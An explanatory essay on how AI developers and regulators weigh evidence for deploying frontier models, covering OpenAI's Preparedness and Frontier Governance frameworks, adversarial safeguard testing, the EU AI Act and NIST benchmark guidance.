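Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. If a model reaches a "Critical" threshold, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

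An average pass rate on ordinary conversations is almost irrelevant to such a threshold. A model that can help someone carry out a serious cyberattack may never do so in a random sample of chats, so the evidence has to come from testers who try to draw the ability out. Whether the safeguards are sufficient is a separate question, and to answer it a company would want to know how often determined attackers get past them.

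OpenAI's framework leaves the weighing to people. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends whether to deploy. OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. This lets the group consider evidence that no formula includes, but the decision is harder for outsiders to predict or check than one based on a published limit.

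The GPT-6.1 Astra decision rested on different evidence, because alignment tests measure what a model tends to do, not what it can do. OpenAI has since changed its controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company considers its original framework, written mostly in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously.

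Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices align with the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. It notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. The newer one also depends on legal thresholds for computing power, which the older one does not use. Computing power is easy to measure before testing, but it doesn't show how often or where a model fails.

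US guidance on benchmarks is voluntary. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance on how to choose benchmarks for a stated purpose, run them, and analyse and report the results. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective and expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

Kaur thinks a regulator can accept a clean benchmark result for common harms if the tester works out the benchmark's size in advance. For harms too rare for any affordable benchmark to detect, Kaur thinks regulators should stop asking for larger benchmarks and require other evidence. An adversarial search could supply some of that evidence if it can distinguish unsafe models from safe ones.
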